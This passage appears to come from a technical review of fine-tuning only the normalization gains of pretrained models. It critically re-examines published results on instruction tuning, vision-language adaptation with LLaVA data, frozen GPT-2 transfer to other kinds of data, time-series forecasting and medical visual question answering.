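LLaMA-Adapter V2 measures instruction following by having GPT-4 compare the system's answers to 80 questions with ChatGPT's. The 65-billion-parameter model received a higher total score than ChatGPT and won on 50 of the questions. The paper also shows examples in which V2 gives fuller answers than the original LLaMA-Adapter.

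It's impossible to tell from these results what the gains contributed. The 65B model has about 1.3 million gains, less than a tenth of the 14 million parameters that Gao and colleagues count as trained. The rest include scales and biases, which can change the model in ways gains can't. A gain multiplies a column of a weight matrix, whereas the scale s multiplies its rows. The scale also applies to the attention-output and W_down matrices, which Llama's gains don't rescale. The bias b can shift a layer's output by the same amount for every token.

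The comparisons don't separate the effects of these parts either. Version 2 differs from the original in both training data and trainable parameters, and the win over ChatGPT depended partly on a large base model. Gao and colleagues say a 7B chatbot trained with their method does not understand context very accurately.

A simpler recipe, "Bias&Norm Tuning", drops the adaptation prompts. LLaMA2-Accessory, an open-source toolkit for training language models, documents it for Llama-2-7B in the guide *Language-only Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*. The training data are again instructions with answers from GPT-4, in a version of the Alpaca dataset. The guide provides a training script and a finished model to download, but no benchmark score for that model. It also includes a variant that adds LoRA. Another guide from the toolkit, *Language-only Full-Parameter Finetuning*, lists bias-and-norm tuning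 among its methods for Gorilla, a task in which the model writes calls to software libraries. Even a good score on Gorilla would reflect the combined effect of training the biases and the gains.

### The missing direct test

A direct test would be to train only the gains of a pretrained decoder model on instructions and score the result on a standard benchmark such as IFEval, MT-Bench or AlpacaEval. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares each answer with one from a reference system.

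As of October 2026, there is no known published result of this kind for text-only training, and no known run that trains only the norms on human preferences between answers. *PEFT-Bench* (2025) does include norm tuning in a comparison across 27 language datasets, and concludes that the method's efficiency can sometimes make up for its weaker performance.

### Reinforcement learning through the norms

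There is one reinforcement learning run that trains only the norms, and its task is mathematics. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 12 parameter-efficient methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already write long chains of reasoning. The model produced eight solutions for each of about 17,400 maths problems, and a program gave each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if not. Training then made the rewarded solutions more likely. Qwen models use RMSNorm, so training the norms here means training only the gains.

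Yin and colleagues then tested the models on six sets of maths problems. The last column below is the unweighted mean of the six accuracies in their results table.

| Training | Share trained | Reported overall score | Mean of six accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Norms only | 0.0035% | 41.8 | 36.1 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.55% | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 44.9 | 38.8 |

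In the results Yin and colleagues report, norm-only training scores 1.3 points above the starting model overall and only 0.7 below LoRA. Their claim that it makes performance "collapse" is therefore too strong. (IA)³, which trains scale vectors in other positions, did collapse, falling to 22.3 in the same table.

But there's no solid evidence of improvement either. The reported overall score is not the plain mean of the six accuracies. By that mean, the norm-only model scored half a point below the starting model, and LoRA matched the starting model. The norm-only model did better than the starting model on two of the six problem sets and worse on four. Three of the sets have just 30 problems each.

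The learning rate may explain the small effect. Every method used 0.00001, while Qi and colleagues tried rates between 0.0002 and 0.01 for LN-tuning. Adam-type optimizers move a parameter by roughly the learning rate or less at each step, so a gain could move by only about 0.01 over the 1,024 steps of this experiment. For a gain near 1, that changes the matching column of weights by about 1%. Training the gains does little at this setting, but the experiment doesn't show what it would do at a higher rate.

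### What the indirect evidence allows

Several experiments with other small sets of parameters suggest that gain-only instruction tuning would work to some extent.

*VeRA* (2023) tests a method that trains scale vectors around frozen random matrices and adds the result to the model's linear layers. On Llama-2-7B, the method trains 1.6 million parameters, against 159.9 million for the LoRA setup it was compared with. After training on about 51,000 instructions, its MT-Bench score closely matched LoRA's 5.19. *Uni-LoRA* (2025) controls all the LoRA weights through about 0.5 million trained parameters and reports instruction-tuning results comparable to LoRA's on the same base model.

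Half a million is less than twice the 266,240 gains of Llama-2-7B, so the number of gains is probably not a fatal obstacle. Their position might be, because both methods add new matrices to the model, which can mix coordinates in ways a gain can't.

BitFit is a closer relative, because it too trains only vectors. He (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Instruction Tuning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on 707 tasks with written instructions and tested it on 119 tasks that it hadn't seen. These are the Rouge-L scores at the best settings for each method:

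| Method | Share trained | Score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 47.8 |
| LoRA | 9.6% | 47.1 |
| Adapter | 6.6% | 46.7 |
| Prefix-tuning | 0.9% | 41.6 |
| BitFit | 0.04% | 41.5 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.001% | 16.3 |

He thinks prompt tuning, which trains only a few vectors at the model's input, learned nothing useful here. If we take its score as a rough floor, BitFit closed about 80% of the gap to full fine-tuning. The test tasks were new, so BitFit learned something general about following instructions, but clearly less than LoRA did.

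A model instruction-tuned through its gains alone would probably follow many simple requests but score below a well-tuned LoRA. This guess is less certain than it may seem, because gains did worse than biases in the one experiment that tested them separately.

### Answer format and new knowledge

A pretrained language model may continue a question with more questions, or answer it and then fail to stop. Instruction tuning corrects this behavior. It may also teach the model new facts or skills, and either change can raise a benchmark score.

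Much of the ability to follow instructions seems to exist before instruction tuning. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) varied how randomly a base model picks its next token and found that, with suitable settings, the model could follow MT-Bench instructions without any examples in its prompt. *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on passages that a stronger language model had continued, with no instructions in the data. This raised its MT-Bench score, while training on ordinary web text did not. The stronger model's text may have shown Llama a writing style that revealed abilities it already had.

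Gains look fairly well suited to this kind of change. If the frozen weights can already produce a helpful answer, training may only need to strengthen some coordinates of the residual stream and weaken others. In that case, a respectable MT-Bench score after gain training would not by itself show that the model had learned anything new. The comparison should include the model before gain training, with well-chosen decoding settings.

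Gains look much less suited to storing knowledge, because a new fact links particular inputs to a particular output, while a gain rescales its coordinate for every token. The gains of Llama-2-7B also take up only half a megabyte, so they can't hold more new information than that, and in practice they would surely hold far less.

Experiments by He with Llama-2-7B show a similar split for LoRA, which is much less restricted than gain training. After training on a broad mixture of instructions, LoRA at rank 512 matched full fine-tuning on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge (49.7 against 49.2), but scored well below it on grade-school maths (29.1 against 37.0) and coding (19.7 against 33.9). At that rank, LoRA trains about 4.2 million parameters for a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, 16 times as many as there are gains in the whole model. If LoRA falls that far short of full fine-tuning on maths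 and code with so many parameters, gain training would probably do at least as badly.

None of these experiments directly tests whether gains can store new facts. One could train only the gains on statements about invented people and places, then ask the model about them in different words. Scoring the same model on IFEval would show whether it had learned to follow instructions without learning the facts.

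## Can gain training make a text model use images?

A language model trained only on text has never received vectors from an image encoder. The main evidence that gain training can help it use them comes from Zhao and colleagues, who released a preprint in December 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in May 2024. Their gains-only models score about as well on photo captioning as their fully fine-tuned models. On yes-or-no questions about what a photo contains, some gains-only models do little better than guessing, as do some of the models they are compared with.

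### The set-up

The image encoder is CLIP, a network trained on image-caption pairs to give matching images and texts similar vectors. A linear connector passes CLIP's features to the language model, which processes them along with the embedded words of the question and generates an answer.

Zhao and colleagues used five language models: Vicuna-7B (a Llama model fine-tuned on conversations), Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and the chat versions of both Llama-2 models. Training had two stages:

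1. The connector trained for three epochs on CC3M, a collection of about 3 million web images with captions.
2. The model trained for one epoch on 80,000 image-text examples from LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. The examples include conversations about an image, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions.

The tuning methods differ only in the second stage. By then the connector has learned to pass on image information that helps the language model write captions, so gain training doesn't have to create this link from nothing.

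The broad variant ("LayerNorm" in the paper) trains the gains, connector, word embeddings and output head. The gains make up about 0.1% of its trainable parameters at the 7B scale. The gains-only variant ("LayerNorm-simp.") freezes everything except the gains.

The LoRA baseline adds rank-32 matrices to the linear layers. It also trains the connector, embeddings and output head, which LoRA normally leaves frozen. Full fine-tuning updates the whole language model and the connector.

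### What the benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | Task | Maximum | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME, perception | Yes/no questions about what an image shows | 2,000 | 750 |
| MME, cognition | Yes/no questions that require reasoning, such as arithmetic or translation | 800 | 300 |
| VQAv2 | Short answers to questions about photos | 100 | – |
| MSCOCO, Flickr30k | Captions for photos | – | – |
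| POPE | Yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image | 100 | 50 |

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has two questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The score for each subtask is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. Random guessing therefore gives 50 + 25 = 75 points per subtask, or 750 for the ten perception subtasks and 300 for the four cognition subtasks. A model that always answers "yes" gets 50 points per subtask, or 500 for perception and 200 for cognition.

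POPE measures how often a model reports objects that aren't in the image. Li, Du and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) after finding that most vision-language models of the time had this problem. It has three versions, in which the absent objects are drawn at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image.

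The caption benchmarks use CIDEr, which measures how many phrases a caption shares with captions that people wrote for the same photo. Distinctive phrases count more than common ones.

### Scores on the five models

The table gives the preprint's scores, rounded, with the three POPE accuracies averaged.

| Model and method | MME perception | MME cognition | VQAv2 | MSCOCO | Flickr30k | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
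| **Vicuna-7B** | | | | | | |
| Full fine-tuning | 625 | 271 | 15.4 | 67.5 | 34.6 | 72.3 |
| LoRA | 552 | 218 | 15.0 | 63.9 | 34.1 | 50.8 |
| Broad variant | 723 | 253 | 17.1 | 80.9 | 48.0 | 76.0 |
| Gains only | 721 | 252 | 23.5 | 79.8 | 46.2 | 64.0 |
| **Llama-2-7B** | | | | | | |
| Full fine-tuning | 661 | 237 | 16.1 | 65.1 | 31.6 | 58.9 |
| LoRA | 395 | 200 | 14.9 | 62.0 | 26.2 | 52.6 |
| Broad variant | 583 | 201 | 16.8 | 88.9 | 49.2 | 66.7 |
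| Gains only | 543 | 205 | 15.0 | 65.1 | 46.9 | 51.7 |
| **Llama-2-chat-7B** | | | | | | |
| Full fine-tuning | 805 | 235 | 15.3 | 66.3 | 26.7 | 62.7 |
| LoRA | 710 | 229 | 15.3 | 57.3 | 25.5 | 60.6 |
| Broad variant | 651 | 219 | 16.6 | 75.3 | 43.8 | 70.5 |
| Gains only | 372 | 169 | 18.4 | 60.0 | 41.6 | 53.0 |
| **Llama-2-13B** | | | | | | |
| Full fine-tuning | 402 | 199 | 18.3 | 73.9 | 45.3 | 51.6 |
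| LoRA | 401 | 189 | 16.1 | 68.8 | 43.7 | 50.7 |
| Broad variant | 526 | 178 | 15.3 | 82.9 | 48.4 | 62.7 |
| Gains only | 403 | 185 | 18.6 | 68.3 | 43.0 | 56.8 |
| **Llama-2-chat-13B** | | | | | | |
| Full fine-tuning | 623 | 221 | 15.2 | 64.2 | 41.8 | 65.6 |
| LoRA | 517 | 214 | 14.4 | 66.3 | 43.1 | 64.9 |
| Broad variant | 929 | 254 | 16.1 | 75.0 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Gains only | 824 | 221 | 13.3 | 52.7 | 40.2 | 72.8 |

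The broad variant has the highest MSCOCO and POPE scores on every model, but it scores lower than full fine-tuning on MME for two of the 7B models and on VQAv2 for Llama-2-13B.

Gain training alone gives more mixed results. Zhao and colleagues report that it beats full fine-tuning by 10% on average over the two caption benchmarks and VQAv2, but trails it by 7.9% on MME. The 10% average combines a lead of about 24% on the 7B models, mostly because of Flickr30k, with a deficit of about 8% on the 13B models.

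This pattern reverses on POPE, where gain training scores 7 to 10 points below full fine-tuning on the 7B models and 5 to 7 points above it on the 13B models. Gain training falls furthest behind on MME perception with Llama-2-chat-7B, where it scores 372 and full fine-tuning scores 805.

At least one of the baseline scores is uncertain. The main results table lists an MSCOCO score of 66.33 for the fully fine-tuned Llama-2-chat-7B, but a later table lists 57.40 for what should be the same model. If the lower score is correct, gain training would outperform this baseline on MSCOCO rather than trail it.

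### Many of the scores are no better than guessing

None of the 20 models in the table reaches the guessing level of 300 on MME cognition. Only three exceed the guessing level of 750 on perception: the fully fine-tuned Llama-2-chat-7B and both norm-tuned versions of Llama-2-chat-13B.

Several models score below the 500 and 200 points that a model would get by always answering "yes", probably because they often failed to give a clear yes or no. The difference between 372 and 805 on Llama-2-chat-7B, where even the higher score is only slightly above guessing, may therefore have more to do with the form of the answers than with how well the two models use images.

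The POPE results have a similar problem. LoRA scores between 50.7 and 52.6 on three of the five models, and full fine-tuning scores 51.6 on Llama-2-13B. Gain training scores 51.7 on Llama-2-7B and 53.0 on its chat version, but it reaches 64.0 on Vicuna and 72.8 on Llama-2-chat-13B, so at least these two gains-only models clearly use information from the image.

The captions are better evidence that the model uses the image, because it's hard to match people's descriptions of a particular photo without knowing what it shows. But CIDEr also rewards matching the style of the human captions. These are short, so a long, accurate description can score worse than a plain sentence. Full fine-tuning on LLaVA's data, which includes detailed descriptions, may teach a model to write at length. A model with only its gains changed may more closely follow the three text-only examples that Zhao and colleagues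 put in the caption prompt. This could explain the large differences on Flickr30k at 7B, and comparing caption lengths would be an easy check.

Answer style probably affects scores on VQAv2 as well, because the expected answers are only one or a few words long. All the scores are low, between 13 and 24 out of 100, so a difference of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence about which model understands images better.

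### Training the gains or the connector

Zhao and colleagues trained the gains and the connector separately on two models to find out which part adapts the model to images. In the table below, MME is the sum of the perception and cognition scores.

| Model and trained part | MME | VQAv2 | MSCOCO | Flickr30k | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | | | | | |
| Gains and connector | 784 | 16.8 | 88.9 | 49.2 | 66.7 |
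| Connector without gains | 417 | 12.7 | 60.4 | 35.9 | 69.5 |
| Gains without connector | 586 | 18.2 | 80.1 | 41.7 | 50.6 |
| **Llama-2-13B** | | | | | |
| Gains and connector | 704 | 15.3 | 82.9 | 48.4 | 62.7 |
| Connector without gains | 695 | 15.2 | 62.6 | 25.1 | 62.6 |
| Gains without connector | 594 | 16.5 | 70.4 | 39.9 | 51.5 |

For captioning, training the gains matters more than training the connector. Freezing the gains lowers the MSCOCO score by 20 to 28 points, while freezing the connector lowers it by 9 to 13. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the norms are effective at adapting the language model to a new domain.

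The POPE scores suggest the opposite. Training the connector without the gains does as well as or better than training both, whereas training the gains without the connector lowers accuracy to chance. Gain training may have mainly changed how these models wrote, while connector training changed what they could tell about the image. This can't be true of all models, because gain training with a frozen connector scored well above chance on Vicuna and Llama-2-chat-13B.

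The results in the "gains without connector" rows also differ from the gains-only results in the main table, probably because the embeddings and output head were still trainable in the former. If so, freezing them as well lowers Llama-2-7B's MSCOCO score from 80.1 to 65.1 but raises its MME total from 586 to 748. On Llama-2-13B, neither score changes by more than about 5 points.

The ablation lacks an important control, the model after the first stage, which has a pretrained connector and an unchanged language model. This model has already trained on captions for three epochs, so without its scores readers cannot tell how much of a gains-only model's captioning ability comes from training the gains.

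The written summary of the ablation also understates the effect of freezing the connector. It reports a 5.4% drop on MME, but the total scores fall by 25% on the 7B model and 16% on the 13B model.

### An encoder that never learned from text

CLIP was trained on captioned images, so its features may already be fairly easy for a language model to use. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced CLIP with a vision transformer trained only to classify ImageNet photos, and again compared norm tuning with full fine-tuning.

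On Llama-2-7B, norm tuning scored 66.2 on MSCOCO, compared with 47.8 for full fine-tuning. On the 13B model, the scores were 64.6 and 51.3. Norm tuning also scored higher on Flickr30k at both sizes. Its captions scored about a quarter lower on CIDEr than those of the broad variant with CLIP, but they still depended on information from the photos.

On POPE, however, all four models scored between 50 and 52. An ImageNet classifier has to encode the main object in a photo, which is useful for a caption, but POPE also includes questions about things in the background. The models may also have simply answered "yes" to nearly every question.

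The result doesn't isolate the effect of training the gains, because norm tuning in this test appears to mean the broad variant, which also trains the connector. The connector could have learned most of the translation from unfamiliar features into vectors the language model could use.

### Fewer training examples

Another experiment divided the training data into 20,000 conversations about images, 20,000 detailed descriptions and 20,000 reasoning examples. The conversations gave by far the best results on both Llama-2-7B and its chat version.

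Zhao and colleagues then trained the broad variant on the 20,000 conversations and compared it with full fine-tuning on all 80,000 examples. Averaged over the five language models, the broad variant's caption scores were 18.4% higher and its MME scores 2.5% lower. They call this "less is more", for both data and parameters.

The average loss on MME was small, but the change varied widely between models. The total was 41% lower on Llama-2-7B, 37% lower on its chat version, and 48% higher on Llama-2-13B. On Llama-2-7B, cutting the data also reduced the broad variant's POPE score from 66.7 to 50.5, which is no better than guessing.

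The compared models also differ in both their training data and which parameters were trained. A model fully fine-tuned on the same 20,000 conversations would show whether norm tuning needs less data, but the results table doesn't include one.

### The claim of a 20% improvement over LoRA

The headline improvement of more than 20% over LoRA at the 13B scale, which also appears in the ICLR version, is for the broad variant. Weighting the five benchmarks equally, with the two MME scores summed and the three POPE scores averaged, gives an improvement of 22% for Llama-2-chat-13B and 14% for Llama-2-13B, an average of 18%. Other reasonable ways of averaging change the individual figures by up to about 3 points, but the average for the two models stays below 20%.

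Much of the 22% average improvement comes from MME; without it, the average is about 11%. The chat model's total MME score is 62% higher than LoRA's, partly because LoRA's perception score of 517 is close to what a model would get by always answering "yes".

The paper claims that training only the gains improves on LoRA by an average of 4.3%. This figure seems to refer to the 13B models, for which the same calculation gives 5% and 4%. The advantage is larger on the 7B models, at 34% for Vicuna, 22% for Llama-2-7B and 7% for Llama-2-chat-7B.

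These percentages may well not hold against a strong LoRA baseline. The LoRA model trains everything the broad variant trains except the gains, and adds low-rank matrices. It is surprising that adding these matrices would make the model so much worse, and poor training settings are a plausible explanation.

Full fine-tuning also looks weak. It scores 661 on MME perception with Llama-2-7B but only 402 with Llama-2-13B, and its POPE score drops from 58.9 to 51.6. A larger model from the same family shouldn't normally be that much worse after the same training.

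Zhao and colleagues searched over 11 learning rates for every method, which is more tuning than many such comparisons receive. However, they chose each method's rate by its score on Flickr30k, which is also one of the five benchmarks they report. They mention no separate validation set for this choice, so the Flickr30k scores may be somewhat too high. They chose the rate this way for every method, so this alone doesn't explain why gain training did better on Flickr30k. The bigger problem may be that the best rate for captions wasn't the best for MME or POPE. The paper also gives only one score for each configuration, with no measure of variation between runs.

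Later work on LLaVA-1.5, a successor to LLaVA, found much smaller differences between methods. *SAN* (2024) compares light methods with a full fine-tuning recipe whose settings LLaVA's developers had carefully tuned. On the 7B model, LoRA with the paper's add-on scores 1.5% higher than full fine-tuning, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA, scores 2.4% higher with the same add-on. This supports the idea that a vision-language model doesn't need full fine-tuning. It also makes it seem more likely that LoRA's poor results in the 2023 experiments came from the set-up than from LoRA itself.

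### Newer vision-language models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the gains-only experiment on a newer vision-language model. Training data have changed a lot since 2023. LLaVA-1.5 uses 665,000 instruction examples, about eight times as many as Zhao and colleagues used, and its connector has more than one layer. More data might help full fine-tuning and LoRA more than gain training, because those methods train many more parameters.

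Comparative studies of light fine-tuning haven't filled this gap. *An Empirical Study on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for MultiModal Large Language Models* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular methods on seven datasets, but not norm tuning. It found that also training the connector improved most of the models, which agrees with the POPE results in the 2023 ablation. *LLaVA Steering* (2024) uses adapters, LoRA, orthogonal fine-tuning and (IA)³ as its baselines. (IA)³ is the closest of these to gain training, but its scale vectors are in different places from the normalization gains.

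*Concept Drift Guided LayerNorm Tuning for Efficient Multimodal Metaphor Identification* (2025) applies norm tuning to a narrower multimodal task, in which a pretrained language model has to recognize metaphors in combinations of images and text. The paper reports an advantage over other ways of constructing the prompt, but this result doesn't show how norm tuning compares with LoRA or with training the connector alone.

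The most informative recent evidence comes from *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026), which compared how models represent a question about an image and the same question with a caption in place of the image. After visual instruction tuning, the two representations became much more alike in the middle layers. The image features appeared to connect to concepts that the language model had already learned from text.

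In another experiment, three models kept more than 90% of their normal average performance when the first six layers did not process the image tokens. Similar cuts to text processing quickly ruined performance on language tasks. The early layers seem to matter much less for images than for text.

Palacios and colleagues then trained only the connector and layers 6 to 16 of the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which kept 98.9% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Training the other layers instead kept 93.7%. For the 4-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the figures were 100.4% for the middle layers and 98.0% for the rest.

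If visual instruction tuning mostly connects image features to existing concepts, a small change to the language model might be enough, which would make the success of gain training less surprising. But these experiments trained every weight in the chosen layers. Eleven layers of a 7B Llama-style model contain about 2.2 billion parameters, more than 8,000 times as many as all its gains. The results suggest which layers to update, but they don't show that training only the gains would be enough.

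A further complication is that image tokens often enter a pre-norm language model with much larger norms than text tokens (*The Unseen Bias*, 2025). Each layer normalizes its input, so the size of the update it adds doesn't grow with the size of the token's vector. Larger vectors therefore change direction more slowly from layer to layer. For example, an update of length 10, added at right angles, turns a vector of length 10 by 45 degrees but a vector of length 100 by only about 6 degrees.

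The paper corrects this by aligning the norms of image and text tokens, and reports better results on both multimodal and text-only benchmarks. Gains can't make this correction directly, because normalization removes a vector's size before the gains act. Larger gains can increase the updates to image tokens, but they also apply to text tokens. A trainable connector can produce shorter vectors, which may be one reason freezing it lowered scores so much on some benchmarks.

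*LaVi* (2025) uses the norms in a different way, by letting them carry the image information themselves. It computes adjustments Δα and Δβ from the image and adds them to the norm's gain α and bias β. For a normalized text vector t̂, the output becomes

(α + Δα) ⊙ t̂ + (β + Δβ)

The image can thus influence text processing without adding a long sequence of image tokens to the input. In ordinary gain training, the gains are the same for every image, so all information about a given image has to come through the connector. LaVi's adjustments vary with the image, but computing them requires additional trained parts, so its results can't show what fixed gains would achieve.

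## Does gain training carry a pretrained model to other domains and kinds of data?

Zhao and colleagues gave their language models images that an encoder had already processed. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) went further and fed bits, pixels and amino acids almost directly into a model pretrained only on text. With nearly all its weights frozen, the model learned to recognize digits and, less well, photos. But a frozen network with random weights could do much of this too. Results are stronger when the pretrained model already handles the kind of data used in the new task, for example when an image model learns new categories from a few examples.

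### The Frozen Pretrained Transformer

Lu and colleagues used GPT-2 with 12 blocks and a width of 768. They froze the attention and feed-forward layers and trained four other parts, with these sizes for CIFAR-10:

| Trained part | What it does | Numbers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | Turns each piece of data into a vector | 13,056 |
| Position embeddings | Mark each piece's place in the sequence | 49,152 |
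| Norms | Two per block, with gains and biases | 36,864 |
| Output layer | Turns the last token's vector into class scores | 7,680 |

The trained parts together make up 0.086% of the model, and the gains are about a sixth of that. Only the frozen attention layers pass information between tokens, so the model can combine tokens only in ways that the pretrained attention matrices allow.

The table below gives test accuracies in percent. The random network has the same architecture and the same trained parts, but its frozen weights were never pretrained.

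| Task | What the model does | GPT-2, frozen | Random, frozen | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit Memory | Restores one of five bit strings from a copy with half the bits hidden | 100 | 75.8 | 100 |
| Bit XOR | Marks where two five-bit strings differ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ListOps | Evaluates nested operations on digits | 38.4 | 34.3 | 38 |
| MNIST | Recognizes handwritten digits | 98.0 | 91.7 | 99.1 |
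| CIFAR-10 | Sorts photos into ten classes | 68.2 | 61.7 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-10 by pixel | Does the same in greyscale, one pixel per token | 38.6 | 36.1 | 42 |
| Protein folds | Picks one of 1,195 folds for an amino-acid sequence | 12.7 | 9.3 | 9 |

The paper's headline score of 72.1% on CIFAR-10 comes from a larger GPT-2 with 36 blocks.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the frozen model performs about as well as a transformer fully trained on each task. This holds for the baselines they used, but those are modest. Large transformers overfitted or became unstable on some of the small datasets, so the fully trained model has only three layers for ListOps and both versions of CIFAR-10. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, beat the frozen GPT-2 when trained from scratch on MNIST (99.5% accuracy) and CIFAR-10 (73.6%), but it did far worse on ListOps and the version of CIFAR-10 that feeds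 in one pixel at a time.

The frozen model also seems to have too little trainable capacity to fit the data. On CIFAR-10 read pixel by pixel, it was no more accurate on its training images (38.5%) than on new ones (38.6%), while the three-layer transformer reached 70% on training images and 42% on new ones. On ordinary CIFAR-10, training GPT-2's feed-forward layers as well raised accuracy from 68.2% to 76.6%, and adding the last attention layer raised it to 80.0%.

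### What the norms contributed

To find out which trained parts mattered, Lu and colleagues started with the output layer alone and added one other part at a time. Adding the norms helped most on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, Bit Memory, adding the input layer helped slightly more.

| Task | GPT-2, output only | GPT-2, output and norms | Random, output only | Random, output and norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
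| Bit Memory | 76 | 94 | 75 | 75 |
| Bit XOR | 56 | 98 | 50 | 100 |
| ListOps | 15 | 36 | 17 | 35 |
| MNIST | 23 | 96 | 25 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 54 | 20 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 by pixel | 17 | 39 | 11 | 34 |
| Protein folds | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

The jump from 23% to 96% on MNIST is striking, but other parts can produce much of it too. Training the position embeddings with the output layer gives 93%, and training the input layer with it gives 85%. The norms therefore add much less when these parts are already trainable. On CIFAR-10, they add 29 points to the output layer alone but only 6.7 points at the end, from 61.5% to 68.2%. (The paper describes the 61.5% run as training just the input and output layers. Elsewhere it gives 53% for that combination, so the position embeddings were probably trainable as well.)

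The output-only scores may also be too low. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues computed GPT-2's features once and fitted an output layer to them by linear regression. This scored 32.8% rather than 15% on ListOps, and 24.7% rather than 17% on pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10. Compared with the 32.8% score, also training the norms improves ListOps by only about 3 points.

### Pretrained and random networks

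Training the norms helps the random network almost as much as it helps GPT-2, and slightly more on Bit XOR. Much of the benefit on these tasks therefore doesn't depend on anything GPT-2 learned from text. This matches what Frankle and colleagues found for random image networks.

Pretraining makes a clear difference on Bit Memory. Half the bits are visible, so a model that copies them and guesses the rest scores 75%. The random network scored 75.8%, which means it recalled almost nothing, while GPT-2 recalled every bit. After training, GPT-2's frozen attention layers picked out the stored string that best matched the partial copy.

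On MNIST, the random network's 91.7% is about what a linear classifier gets on the raw pixels (92%). GPT-2's 98.0% is a real improvement, but it may have little to do with language. Lu and colleagues also tested a network with random weights that had the same mean and spread in each layer as GPT-2's. It scored 97.2% on MNIST and 100% on Bit Memory, so much of the benefit of pretraining on these two tasks may come from having weights of a suitable size. On CIFAR-10, however, the same change lowered accuracy to 56.5%, below the ordinary random network, so weight size doesn't explain all of the benefit.

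Pretraining on data other than text also worked for some tasks. A transformer pretrained on images reached 72.5% on CIFAR-10, better than GPT-2 of the same size, but only 7.5% on protein folds. One pretrained only on Bit Memory reached 97.8% on MNIST. GPT-2 also trained faster than the random network, needing about a quarter as many steps on MNIST and a fortieth as many on Bit XOR.

### Time series and speech

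Researchers soon applied the recipe to time series such as electricity demand. One Fits All, a 2023 system, cuts a series into short patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a mostly frozen GPT-2. In the version that *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) re-ran, GPT-2 has six layers, and only its norms and position embeddings are trainable. The forecaster S²IP-LLM (2024) trains the same two parts of GPT-2, and its paper cites Lu and colleagues and One Fits All as reasons for freezing the rest.

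The 2024 paper *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* reports that removing the language model from forecasters built on one doesn't hurt their accuracy. If so, good forecasts from a GPT-2 with trained norms could come from the small trained layers around GPT-2, and are not evidence that the norms have adapted its knowledge to a new kind of data.

In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Time-Series Forecasting*, Kumavat, Brunner and Flouris (2026) provide evidence on both sides. They compared a frozen pretrained GPT-2 with a frozen, randomly initialized one inside the same forecaster. They divided each forecast's average error by that of a simple rule that repeats the value from one season earlier. Pretraining lowered this ratio from 0.322 to 0.229 on one dataset of electrical transformer readings, from 0.401 to 0.386 on another, and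 from 2.050 to 1.259 on weather data.

But a random network is easier to beat than a simple model with no network at all, because random layers can scramble a signal that the simple model would have used directly. DLinear, which is little more than a linear map from past to future values, had a better average rank than the GPT-2 forecaster (2.87 against 3.89 among eight methods, over 63 test settings), though the difference was not statistically significant. Each score in these comparisons also comes from a single forecast, so small differences such as 0.401 against 0.386 mean very little.

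The experiment doesn't test gain training either. The number of trained parameters is too small to include GPT-2's own norms, and the one trained norm acts on the patches before they enter GPT-2. The forecaster relies mainly on an adapter after the last block. Without the adapter, the error on one dataset rose from 0.386 to 1.065. Training GPT-2's norms in place of the adapter would be a useful comparison.

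A similar problem arises in speech translation, where a 2020 method by Xian Li and colleagues tunes the attention layers of pretrained models along with their norms, so we can't attribute its success to the norms alone.

### Medical images

In medicine, a model may have to move between closely related kinds of data, such as scans from different hospitals. In *Efficiency in Focus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted LLaVA-Med, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model already trained on medical images and conversations, using Slake, a set of 14,028 questions and answers about radiology images. They then tested the adapted models on VQA-RAD, which has similar images but differently worded questions.

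In the runs below, everything outside the language model's blocks stayed frozen. Norm training changed 262,144 gains, all except those of the final norm. The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Trained part | Share trained | Slake | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 0.004% | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| LoRA on queries and values | 0.14% | 60.6 | 61.4 |
| Prefix-tuning | 15.5% | 60.9 | 61.4 |
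| Attention layers | 30.5% | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Feed-forward layers | 41.0% | 65.2 | 57.2 |

Gain training came within about 2 points of the best method on Slake and did best on VQA-RAD. Training the feed-forward layers gave the highest score on Slake but the lowest on VQA-RAD, which suggests that those models fitted Slake too closely.

Gain training's lead over LoRA on VQA-RAD is less secure. It amounts to 21 of 451 questions, and it disappeared when Chen and colleagues also trained the connector and output head, with LoRA scoring 65.4% and gain training 65.2%.

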